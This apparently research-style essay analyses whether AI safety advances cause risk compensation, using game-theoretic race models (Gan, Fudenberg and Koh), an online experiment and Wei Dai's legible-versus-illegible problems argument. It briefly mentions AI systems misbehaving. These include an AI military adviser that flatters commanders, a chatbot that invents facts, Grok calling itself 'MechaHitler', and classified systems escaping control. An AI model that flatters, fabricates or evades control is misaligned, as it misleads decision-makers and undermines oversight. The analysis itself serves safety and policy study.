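The payoff is highest where a little more performance adds as much expected gain as it takes away through added risk. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 = k(x + D), so the actor chooses

x = 1/k − D

or 2, whichever is lower. Safety discoveries reduce k. With D = 0.5, the results are:

| k | Performance chosen | Safety if performance had stayed at 0.5 | Actual safety |
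|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 61% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 78% | 47% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 88% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 95% | 82% |

A discovery that halves k would raise safety from 61% to 78% if the actor left its system unchanged. Instead, the actor triples performance, and safety falls to 47%. Safety is lowest, at about 45%, when k is 0.4 and the actor reaches the boundary. Further discoveries then raise safety, but it returns to 61% only when k has fallen by three quarters. At k = 0.1, the actor is much safer than at the start, though less safe than if it had left its system unchanged.

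The actor benefits from the discovery that lowers safety. When k falls from 1 to 0.5, its expected payoff rises from 0.11 to 0.44, because the larger prize outweighs the added risk. Suppose a disaster would also cause outsiders a loss of 5. Their expected loss, like that of the pedestrians in the seat-belt example, then rises. It goes from about 2.0 to 2.6, an increase larger than the actor's gain.

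In this model, a safety discovery can make a reckless actor safer and a cautious one less safe. For example, two actors might both start with k = 0.5. The reckless one ignores the harm from a disaster (D = 0) and is already at the boundary, with a safety of 37%. The cautious one has a D of 1.5 and chooses a performance of only 0.5, which gives it a safety of 78%. If a discovery then halves k to 0.25, the reckless actor cannot raise its performance any further, so its safety rises to 61%. The cautious actor raises its performance to the boundary, and its safety falls to 61%. Modeling Cooperation similarly concludes from the full model that safety improvements may be most useful when developers are not safety-conscious.

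Risk compensation is a weaker objection to safety research that reaches strategic programmes if those programmes are as reckless as their critics fear, because a programme that already takes every available risk can't respond to safer methods by taking more. Sceptics who say that competition has pushed states to their limits can't also expect those states to cancel each safety gain by taking further risks.

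Whether a military programme is at the boundary depends on what counts as performance. The American programme is probably close to it in its choice of models, since Hegseth wants the newest ones within 30 days of release. It could take more risk in how much it lets them do. For example, nobody had connected Claude to a weapon, but commanders might be tempted to connect a more reliable model. The boundary also moves as companies release more capable models, so a programme that can't take more risk this year may be able to next year.

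### What a full reversal depends on

The one-actor example makes a reversal look more likely than Trager and his co-authors think it is. In their model, a discovery can raise the total risk only if it improves safety at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation describes both assumptions as restrictive and a reversal as highly unlikely in practice. The example has no rival, so it needs no formula for who wins, but it assumes that a lower k improves safety at every level of performance. It also assumes that twice the performance is worth twice as much.

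If extra performance brings diminishing returns, the offset can be partial from the start. Suppose the actor gains 1 − e^(−x) instead of x, and loses only that gain in a disaster. When k falls from 1 to 0.5, safety rises from 50% to 58%. It would have risen to 71% if the actor had not increased performance, so the increase cancels a little over 60% of the safety benefit.

Discoveries that don't scale with performance reduce the risk in the full model. The original one-actor example, with D = 0.5, helps explain why. Suppose a discovery halves k only for systems with a performance of up to 0.5. The actor then stays at 0.5, because a stronger system would lose the new protection, and safety rises from 61% to the full 78%. Similarly, a method for checking the summaries a chatbot writes for intelligence analysts might give a programme a reason to keep using the chatbot, if the method fails on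 agents that plan whole campaigns.

The effect on risk also depends on who receives the discovery. In the model, total risk can fall if only the leader's safety improves. It can also fall if the laggard's improves instead, when the leader is already at the performance boundary and can't respond by going further. Most commercial safety research is hard to direct to one competitor because anyone can read a published method, but a company could share some results only with selected governments.

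*AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024), a philosophy paper, argues that safety measures can do harm even without a competitor. It compares AI to a climber who is certain to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she gets higher before she falls, and the fall is worse. Similarly, a safety measure might postpone an AI system's first serious failure until the system is powerful enough to cause far more damage.

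The conclusion follows if the failure is certain and the measure only delays it. But some measures prevent a failure or limit its damage, and a delay may give people time to learn how to avoid the failure. The argument is strongest against methods that hide small faults without removing their cause, because developers then lose the early accidents that would have warned them.

### Races between two states

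Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, apply similar reasoning to great powers. They model two states that compete over a new technology, where one leads and the other may catch up. A disaster would harm both. They study when a state will deploy the technology before learning how to limit its risks.

The results depend heavily on enmity, which is how bad each state thinks it would be if the other won. When enmity is moderate, or when the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up. When enmity is high and the laggard is not far behind, it takes more risk by neglecting safety. In that case, the risk to both states falls if the laggard catches up, because it no longer needs to take that extra risk.

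A simple calculation, separate from their model, shows the logic. Suppose a lagging state is almost certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys an untested system now, it has a 30% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses anyway. Let a disaster cost it 100 and a rival's victory cost it E. Waiting costs E, while gambling costs on average

0.1 × 100 + 0.6 × E = 10 + 0.6E.

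The laggard therefore gambles if E is above 25. If it is so far behind that the untested system has only a 2% chance of winning, its expected loss from gambling is 10 + 0.88E, so it gambles only if E is above 83. A capable laggard is dangerous because it has a real chance of winning, but only if it takes the risk.

The same numbers show why a safety gain helps more reliably when enmity is high. If researchers halve the untested system's chance of causing a disaster to 5%, and the capable laggard's chance of winning stays at 30%, the laggard now gambles whenever E is above about 14.

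| Cost to the laggard of a rival's victory | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (moderate enmity) | Waits, so it adds no risk | Gambles, with a 5% risk of disaster |
| 50 (high enmity) | Gambles, with a 10% risk | Gambles, with a 5% risk |

The moderately hostile state used to hold back, and the discovery tempts it to act. The very hostile state was going to act anyway, so the discovery only makes its action less dangerous. More generally, Stafford and his co-authors say that risk compensation weakens or reverses the effect of safety improvements when competitors are not already deploying the riskiest technologies.

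High enmity is still bad for everyone. Before the discovery, only the very hostile state risks a disaster. To judge whether their work could backfire in a strategic programme, researchers should therefore ask whether its leaders are holding back a system because it is unsafe. If they are, a modest safety improvement may be just enough to persuade them to deploy it. If they have already deployed the system, making it safer is much more likely to help.

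### How much of the gain competitors might give back

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the offset in a model of three AI companies. They race from when AI automates machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Safety research builds up knowledge over time, which lowers the hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet.

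A company that slows down gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. Let V be the amount of hazard, added up over the whole period, that one more month of delay removes. In equilibrium the companies race at the speed where

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a reward is worth if it arrives a month later), κ measures how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the total value at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 8.3% a month. If the companies acted as a single company, they would accept a month of delay for a reduction of only 0.25%. Competing companies move faster because each counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds and hopes to take the prize from the others.

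In Gan's model, the companies start by spending half of their computing power on capability research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan then makes safety research 25% more productive. If the companies kept their spending on capability research at half, the risk would fall to 63%. But a month of delay now removes less risk, so they raise that share to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. When Gan tries larger improvements, up to a doubling of productivity, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

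Requiring the companies to spend more on safety has a similar result. If each company must raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, it puts all the rest into capability research, but the risk still falls from 75% to about 54%.

Less productive safety research can also speed up the race. When Gan reduces its productivity by a quarter, the companies spend as much on capability research as the model allows, because they would no longer learn enough by waiting to make it worthwhile, and the risk reaches 89%. Slower safety research therefore doesn't reliably keep developers cautious, and in some other models faster safety research helps competitors hold back together.

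Gan's percentages are illustrative. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the companies would spend half their computing power on research. In the model, the companies can take more risk only by moving faster towards a fixed level of capability. They can't use safer methods to build something more powerful or to give their systems more authority. A military programme could do both, so its offset might be larger.

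### An experiment with 338 people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 participants online and paired them to play companies in a race. In each round, a participant chose either Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and whoever got further won a prize.

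Each Unsafe choice raised a participant's chance of a setback, which would make a winner lose everything earned in the race. Participants who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum chance, which the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%. If people compensate for risk, they should choose Unsafe more often when the maximum is lower. The researchers found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% maximums, the comparison they had planned in advance. Participants often chose Unsafe even when the maximum was 90%.

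This is mild evidence that extra risk-taking would not cancel much of the benefit of safer methods. If people hardly change their choices when the risk falls from 90% to 60%, they keep most of the added safety. But the researchers could have missed a small effect, and the setback harmed only the player who took the risk. The participants were also members of the public playing for modest sums, not officials or AI developers.

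The rival's behaviour made more difference. In the fullest version of the analysis, when a participant was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had chosen Unsafe. Participants who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, though this result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. It fits what Stafford and his co-authors expect of capable laggards. The researchers looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

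### Evidence from real developers

There is no direct evidence yet that an AI developer has accepted more danger because a safety method improved. The closest case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic completed in 2026. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* quotes Anthropic describing it as the best-aligned model the company had released "by a significant margin". Anthropic also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

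*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, quotes an analogy Anthropic used to explain the apparent contradiction. A careful, experienced mountain guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice, because clients will follow an expert up a mountain they would never attempt with a beginner. Anthropic added in its risk report that people used Mythos Preview more autonomously than any earlier model.

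The case shows that a better-aligned system can bring more risk, but it does not show that better alignment caused the increase. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than earlier models, especially at software engineering and cybersecurity. People may have given it more freedom because it could do more, and might have done so even if its alignment had not improved. In that case, better alignment lowered the risk from a model that would have existed anyway.

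Anthropic's release decisions are equally hard to interpret. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026) reported that the company limited access to Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5 more widely, with safeguards. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described a filter that passes a broad range of biology questions to an older model, and a rule that users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. He considered Fable 5 clearly the best model available.

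The safeguards may have made Anthropic willing to release a more capable model than it otherwise would have. That would be risk compensation in the tradeoff model's sense, but the release could still be safer than the alternative. Without the safeguards, competitors might have pressured Anthropic to release the model with weaker protection, or they might have released similar models themselves.

A better test would take a safety method that adds nothing to a model's capability and compare what developers allowed their systems to do before and after adopting it. For a military programme, the most useful records would be the permissions it gives to AI agents: which networks they can enter, which actions need a human's approval, and when those rules changed. If commanders relaxed the rules soon after a new monitoring tool arrived, while similar units without the tool kept theirs, that would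 be good evidence that extra risk-taking was offsetting the tool's safety benefit. Accident records from the same units could then show whether the added risk was larger than the benefit.

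## Whether faster safety research makes mutual restraint possible

A safety discovery can lead a developer to take more risk, but it can also give two rivals a reason to slow down together. If safety knowledge advances quickly, a developer that moves no faster than that knowledge still makes good progress, so it gives up less by holding back. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this idea with two competing firms and is the main formal argument that safety research can moderate a race. The paper appeared in September 2026, soon after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down and let safety research catch up.

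### Two firms and a moving threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total of its past progress. The safety threshold is the level of capability that people know how to handle. It rises at a fixed speed g, which lies between 0 and 1, so a racing firm's capability always grows faster than the threshold. Pacing means that two firms that have reached the threshold both advance at speed g, which keeps them at the threshold as it rises.

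The risk depends only on the capability of the more capable firm. There is no danger while that firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard that either stays constant or rises with the distance from the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. After a pause begins, the firms remain in danger until the threshold rises to the more capable firm's level.

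A firm's profit grows at rate a with its own capability and shrinks at rate b with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a is larger than b, so both firms earn more if they advance equally. Firms discount future profits at rate r.

In an equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing only its own strategy. Which equilibria exist depends on the hazard. If the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium keeps two level firms at the threshold permanently. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. If it is in between, both are equilibria, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.

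### When pacing is worth more than racing

Suppose the firms start level at the threshold, and that the hazard above it is a constant h.

If both pace, their profits grow at the rate g(a − b) and there is no risk. For each unit of today's profit, the whole future stream is worth

1 / (r − g(a − b)).

If both race, profits grow faster, at the rate a − b, but the firms may not survive to collect them. The hazard works like an addition to the discount rate, so the stream is worth

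1 / (r + h − (a − b)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if the first denominator is no larger than the second, which simplifies to

h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up when they pace. Faster safety research makes it smaller.

For example, let a − b be 0.2, h be 0.10 and r be 0.3, with time in years. If g is 0.25, the cutoff is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. The hazard is below the cutoff, and racing is worth 5.0 against 4.0 for pacing. If g is 0.75, the cutoff falls to 0.05, which is below the hazard. Racing is still worth 5.0, but pacing is now worth 6.7. AI above the threshold is as dangerous as before, but the firms now prefer restraint because they give up less by it.

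### Why the race can continue anyway

A pacing equilibrium exists if and only if h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b). Even then, the firms may end up racing, because racing also remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)a.

The two cutoffs differ because slowing down alone costs more than slowing down together. When both firms slow down, each loses some growth from its own progress but also suffers less from its rival's. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses the same growth and gets nothing back. With a = 0.5, b = 0.3 and a hazard of 0.10, the outcomes are:

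| Speed of safety research, g | Hazard needed for pacing | Hazard that ends racing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.375 | Racing only |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.125 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.05 | Pacing only |

Fudenberg and Koh give an example from the middle region. With their figures, two level firms would each earn 0.40 by pacing forever and about 0.345 by racing. But a firm with a small lead earns only about 0.340 if it slows down until a racing rival catches up and then races too. It does slightly better by racing from the start, although both firms would prefer it if both paced.

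In the table, very fast safety research ends the race because even a small step above the threshold brings the full hazard. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can remain an equilibrium however close g comes to 1 if the hazard instead starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. The threshold stays close behind the racing firms, so the hazard grows slowly and the firms have little reason to stop. With the values of a, b and r used above, racing remains an equilibrium at every g if each unit of distance adds less than 0.05 to the hazard.

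Faster safety research can make a race of that kind much safer even if nobody slows down. If each unit of distance adds 0.04 to the hazard, ten years of racing carry a 78% chance of disaster when g is 0.25, but only 2% when g is 0.99.

Restraint is also harder if AI is already far above the threshold, because the firms have to pause until safety research catches up, losing growth while the danger continues. In the example with a constant hazard and g = 0.75, two level firms will pause only if safety research can catch up within about 15 months. If it needs longer, they race forever, even though they would have paced if they had started at the threshold. With g = 0.9, they will wait up to about 25 months. A government that thinks safety knowledge is many years behind would see little point in such a pause.

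Fudenberg and Koh model firms and add only that their results might apply to the United States and China. States differ from firms in that military strength is mostly relative. If two rival armies improve equally, neither gains much, so a and b are nearly equal. As a − b approaches zero, so does the hazard needed to make pacing worthwhile, and even slow safety research would be enough. Each state is still tempted to race, though, because the cutoff for racing depends only on a. Two hostile states may therefore have a stronger shared interest in restraint than two companies do, but they will still race if each expects the other to continue.

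### More safety work or a limit on speed

Gan, who models three companies and no states, is much less optimistic about safety work without a limit on speed. Even if every company devotes a quarter of its computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe stays above one half. A common rule that sets one level of capability research for all the companies, chosen to maximise their combined payoff, reduces the chance far more.

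| What the companies do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Race, with 5% of computing power on safety | 75.0% |
| Race, with 25% on safety | 53.6% |
| One company almost stops capability research and the others respond | 57% |
| Follow a common rule that may add at most 12 months, with 5% on safety | 47% |
| Follow a common rule without that limit, with 5% on safety | 5.8% |
| Follow a common rule without that limit, with 25% on safety | 4.1% |

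The 4.1% risk requires both the common rule and the larger safety share, but the rule accounts for most of the reduction, since it lowers the risk to 5.8% even with the original share. The rule is so strict that, at the original safety share, the companies put only 0.06% of their computing power into capability research, and the period that takes 18 months in a race takes 69 months. A rule that could delay them by at most a year would leave the risk at 47%, not far below the risk when they race with more safety work.

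Gan assumed the inputs rather than measuring them. If the race carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The ranking is therefore more informative than the figures. By the same reasoning, Gan expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, will not slow the race.

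Restraint by one company achieves only 27% as much as the common rule does at the same safety share. When one company almost stops capability research, its two rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on it from 50% to 35%, so most of the danger remains. If one of those rivals were a secret government programme that ignored the rule, the others could comply fully and still face much of the risk.

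### Secret progress

Pacing depends on each side noticing when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version of their model with hidden capabilities, in which each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys its system. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead afterwards. A longer lag therefore makes secret racing more attractive.

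Faster safety research makes pacing less vulnerable to secrecy, because each month of cheating then brings a smaller lead. Applying their formula to the example above, with a constant hazard of 0.10, gives these limits:

| Speed of safety research, g | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | About 1 year |
| 0.7 | About 3 years |
| 0.75 | About 6½ years |
| 0.8 or more | Any lag |

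The numbers depend on the assumed profits and hazard, but the pattern matters for strategic programmes. A company eventually has to release a model to earn money from it, whereas an intelligence agency can use a system for years without showing it to anyone, so the lag may have no end. In that case, pacing is possible only in the last row, where each side prefers to pace whatever the other does.

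The version with hidden capabilities probably understates the problem. In it, a hidden system brings neither profit nor danger until its owner deploys it, but a classified system can give an army an advantage, or escape control, while the army's rivals don't know it exists. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators track their internal systems, but no government has an obvious reason to admit a rival's evaluators to a classified project.

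Faster detection does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper whose analysis of firms may also apply to states, models a race in which stopping is permanent. The danger comes only from developing AI, so it ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, the race always ends by a predictable point. If they find out too slowly, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

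This endless race is ruled out only if firms learn quickly enough that a rival has stopped, and they need to learn faster when the hazard of a disaster is lower. In one example, racing firms would meet a disaster after a year on average, and the endless race becomes an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. If the hazard is 40% lower, the limit falls to seven years.

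They then added distrust. Each firm suspects that its rival may be irrational and will never stop. Suppose the hazard is one a year, as in their example, and each firm sees only about an 8% chance that the other is rational. If news of a stop takes three years on average, two rational firms can still agree to stop on a known date. If it takes two years, they can't, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Quicker news makes waiting for confirmation less dangerous, so each firm would rather keep racing until it has confirmed that the other stopped. If the news takes only three months, stopping becomes possible again, because the first firm to stop can expect a rational rival to follow soon. A large improvement in monitoring would therefore help, but a modest one could do harm.

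*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a dangerous military technology. Each starts with a level of research capability and decides how much performance to give up for safety. The winner uses the technology, which could cause a disaster that harms both states. The more safety the winner chose, the less likely a disaster is.

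If the states learn each other's capability, they compete less when they find they are far apart, but both neglect safety in order to win when they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect usually outweighs the second, so public information about capabilities is less risky than private information. The exception is a highly decisive race, in which even a small lead almost guarantees victory. In their formula, a state that is ahead by 0.1 units of performance has a 52% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, and a 99% chance if it is 50.

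A race for a large prize need not be decisive in this sense. Officials may believe that the first state to build superintelligence will dominate the world, yet have little idea whether a six-month lead would let them build it first. In that case the model supports openness about capabilities. Ignorance of a rival's capabilities contributed to the Manhattan Project. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

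Safety researchers could supply some of this information by developing reliable capability tests, but only about systems they can examine. Gan considers the opposite of complete secrecy, where every company publishes its capability findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, and they all slow to the pace set by the common rule. A secret programme would undermine this, because it could use everyone else's findings without publishing its own.

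### How people behaved in an open race

The models assume that players respond to what their rivals do. Participants did so in the online race run by Fernández Domingos and Han. They were more likely to choose Unsafe, the faster and riskier option, after their opponent had chosen it. The race involved no secrecy, since participants could see their opponent's last choice, progress and accumulated risk.

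Mutual restraint gave players a higher expected score than both choosing Unsafe only when the risk was high. In each round, players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. The winner of the race also received 100 points, which the players split if they tied. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect 68 each before accounting for the chance of losing everything. That chance lowers the figure to 61 points if the maximum risk is 10%, 27 if it is 60%, and 7 if it is 90%.

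Two participants facing the higher risks would have done much better if both had chosen Safe, but Unsafe choices remained common. Participants who chose Unsafe at first tended to choose it again.

Fernández Domingos and Han then simulated a population of players who copy successful strategies. When the maximum risk was 10%, always choosing Unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent. At 90%, it was to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. This agrees with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that greater danger favours restraint.

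The experiment only partly tests the theory, because one player's setback did not harm the other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ruins both firms, so the leader has a reason to help its rival stay safe. The results tentatively suggest that openness alone doesn't produce restraint. If one side begins by racing, a rival that copies it will race too.

### Whether racing starves safety research

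Fudenberg and Koh treat the speed of safety research as fixed, whatever the firms do. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing slows safety research relative to capability and makes much of it less useful. They focus mainly on states, especially the United States and China.

They argue partly that a race leaves less time for safety research. If a race doubles the speed of development, each generation of AI is at the frontier for half as long before a stronger one replaces it, so researchers have half as long to study it or use it as an assistant. Competition also draws people and computing power from safety work to capability work.

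Supporters of racing reply that slowing AI development would also slow safety research, because researchers need powerful models both to study and to help with the work. But suppose AI passes through three levels before it becomes dangerous at the fourth, and researchers learn 1, 2 and 4 units a month at those three levels. If each level lasts 12 months, they learn 84 units before the dangerous level arrives. If a race cuts each level to six months, they learn 42.

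After 18 months, the racers know more, with 42 units to the slower developers' 24. But the racers have also reached the dangerous level, while the slower developers have another 18 months to prepare for it. The need for powerful models is therefore a good argument against stopping AI early and permanently, but a weak one for rushing through the levels at which researchers could still learn safely.

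The argument also depends on what developers do with the results of safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much of this research tests whether a system is too dangerous to build or use. The results protect people only if someone can stop the project. Finding that a military agent is unsafe achieves little if commanders will deploy it anyway because a rival is close behind. Similarly, some defences work only up to a certain level of capability, so someone must be able to halt development before AI passes that level.

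If they are right, a race can sustain itself. In the example with a hazard of 0.10 and a − b of 0.2, pacing is possible only if g is at least 0.5. Suppose safety research would advance at 0.6 in calm conditions, but competition draws away enough staff to cut it to 0.4. The rivals can then no longer keep to the threshold, and the resulting race draws away still more staff. The same process could work in reverse if outside funding kept safety research above 0.5 during a tense period. Commercial researchers, whose budgets don't depend on a defence ministry, might be able to maintain that rate, provided their work also raises the threshold for the military's systems.

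The argument does not show that each state would be better off holding back alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate it with a table in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, while a lone racer gets 4 and its restrained rival gets 0. Their points about safety lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1. But a state that expects its rival to race still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it races. They therefore also rely on the claim that a state can influence whether its rival races, through cooperation or deterrence.

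### Why other models predict an offset

Developers respond to better safety methods by going faster in Gan's model, the safety-performance tradeoff model, and Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. In the pacing equilibrium, firms move at exactly the speed of safety research, so any increase in that speed makes them develop faster. Their risk stays at zero only because the model assumes no risk at or below the threshold. If AI at the threshold carried a hazard of 1% a year, faster safety research would not reduce that hazard for firms that were already pacing. The tradeoff model has no such safe zone, because every gain in performance adds some danger.

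The models also differ in what safety research changes. In Fudenberg and Koh's main result, it raises the threshold faster. If it lowers the hazard above the threshold instead, it can have the opposite effect. In the example with g = 0.75, pacing requires a hazard of at least 0.05. If researchers cut the hazard from 0.10 to 0.04, pacing is no longer an equilibrium, so the firms race and face a 33% chance of disaster over ten years. Before the cut, that ten-year risk was zero if they were pacing and 63% if they were already racing.

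*Racing to Ruin* has no safety threshold. In one of its examples, Fudenberg and Koh show that firms stop when the hazard rises to a, the rate at which progress raises their profits. Suppose a is 0.5 and the hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a continuous rate of 40% a year. The firms stop after 2.3 years, with a 53% chance of disaster along the way. If safety researchers halve the starting hazard, the firms continue for 4.0 years, and the chance of disaster rises to 63% because they spend longer approaching the same level of hazard.

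The models also differ in whether rivals can respond to each other. In Gan's model, each company chooses one level of capability research and keeps to it, so none can reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. A promise to pace development would therefore fail, though Gan accepts that strategies which respond to rivals could change the result. Developers in the tradeoff model likewise choose a single point on a curve. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, firms watch each other continuously, and in the middle region the threat of a renewed race helps keep them at the threshold.

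Safety methods can fit either set of assumptions. A test that establishes that AI agents are safe up to a stated level of autonomy, and unsafe beyond it, raises the threshold and gives rivals a point at which to stop. It could support restraint between two military programmes if both trusted it and could see whether the other had passed the limit. A monitor that catches half of all failures at every level of autonomy lowers the hazard without providing a stopping point. It would reduce the danger if the programmes were already racing, but it could weaken their reason for holding back if they were not.

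## How safety findings change what leaders decide

Safety findings can influence a military programme that uses none of the companies' models or methods. Worrying findings may make its leaders more cautious, while news that researchers have fixed a dangerous fault may make them bolder. Both effects depend on whether the leaders believe the findings and care about them.

### Why solving a well-known problem might backfire

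In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, argues that good news of this kind can do more harm than good. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. A problem is illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. He admits that real problems lie on a spectrum between the two. His argument has four premises:

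1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let others deploy it, while a legible problem remains open.
2. Solving legible problems therefore brings deployment forward.
3. Leaders may well deploy a system that has illegible problems, because they don't know about them.
4. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve those problems.

He concludes that work on highly legible problems does little to prevent an existential catastrophe and may make one more likely. He also concludes that explaining an illegible problem to the people in charge is almost as good as solving it.

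Wei Dai gives the example of a legible problem in a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons, which most companies would not release. He has also tried over the years to explain less understood dangers, including AI that manipulates people, whether or not anyone intends it. An AI military adviser could have both kinds of fault. Officers might refuse to use it because it invents facts, as the chatbot in the case of the Chinese ship apparently did. Once researchers have fixed that, officers might rely on the adviser even though it also tends to tell commanders what they want to hear, because nobody has looked for that fault.

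To see when the argument works, suppose a system has a known fault with a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a hidden, independent fault with a 5% chance. The combined risk is 14.5%, but leaders count only the faults they know about, so they put it at 10%.

| What researchers do | A leader who accepts up to 4% | A leader who accepts up to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Waits | Deploys, with a real risk of 14.5% |
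| Solve the known fault | Deploys, with a real risk of 5% | Deploys, with a real risk of 5% |
| Explain the hidden fault | Waits | Deploys, with a real risk of 14.5% |
| Do both | Waits | Deploys, with a real risk of 5% |

Solving the known fault harms only the cautious leader, who then thinks the system is safe although it still has a hidden fault. He would refuse a 5% risk if he knew about it, so he is not compensating for risk. The same research benefits the leader under pressure, and explaining the hidden fault to him does not change his decision.

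### Whether leaders really wait

The argument therefore depends on its first premise, which a commenter on the post called the "halt assumption" and doubted. The commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Everyone could understand that problem, but it did not stop the contract. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that the contract was one of four that the Pentagon signed with AI companies that month, each worth up to $200 million. Officials had presumably planned it before the incident, so it shows only that they did not think the incident justified a delay.

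Another commenter expected competition to make leaders deploy a system even if researchers had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. If a defence minister would likewise deploy a system despite flaws he knows about, researchers help most by fixing those flaws, which is the opposite of Wei Dai's advice.

Wei Dai replied that his argument still holds for whichever problems stop deployment. This keeps the argument valid but narrows it, because it no longer covers problems that leaders understand but tolerate. To apply it, researchers would need to know what would delay deployment in a particular programme.

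Political bias in chatbots may be one such problem for the Pentagon. Wei Dai had suggested, as an example, that "wokeness" was probably the problem that holds up a release at xAI. On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon gave its buyers standard contract language requiring language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), which relied on DefenseScoop's reporting. The government-wide rule behind this language directs agencies to be ready to end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, but it does not bind national security systems.

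Risks in operational use seem less likely to stop a project. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's own principles for responsible AI. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and a team that finds risks may simply be careful. Still, the survey does not support the idea that a known risk stops military work.

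### Other objections to the argument

Some legible problems matter a great deal but don't slow anyone down. One commenter's example was the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave. A poor version would make the models more dangerous, but the commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would slow down because of it. Improving the document would then make the models safer without removing a reason to delay. The same would apply to a military agent's instructions for when to stop and ask a human, if commanders would deploy the agent even with bad instructions.

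Problems also tend to become easier to solve as they become legible, because researchers can then reproduce them in experiments. Wei Dai summarises Paul Christiano as arguing that work on an understood problem can be a necessary step towards a less understood one. For instance, researchers may need to learn how to align today's models before they can align much stronger ones. Wei Dai answers that researchers should then ask whether an even more obscure problem deserves their time.

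Failed research on a legible problem may even delay deployment. One commenter gave the example of resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. If attackers keep defeating every defence, the published results are an argument for caution. A defence ministry that had hoped to solve the problem within a year might learn from them that it can't.

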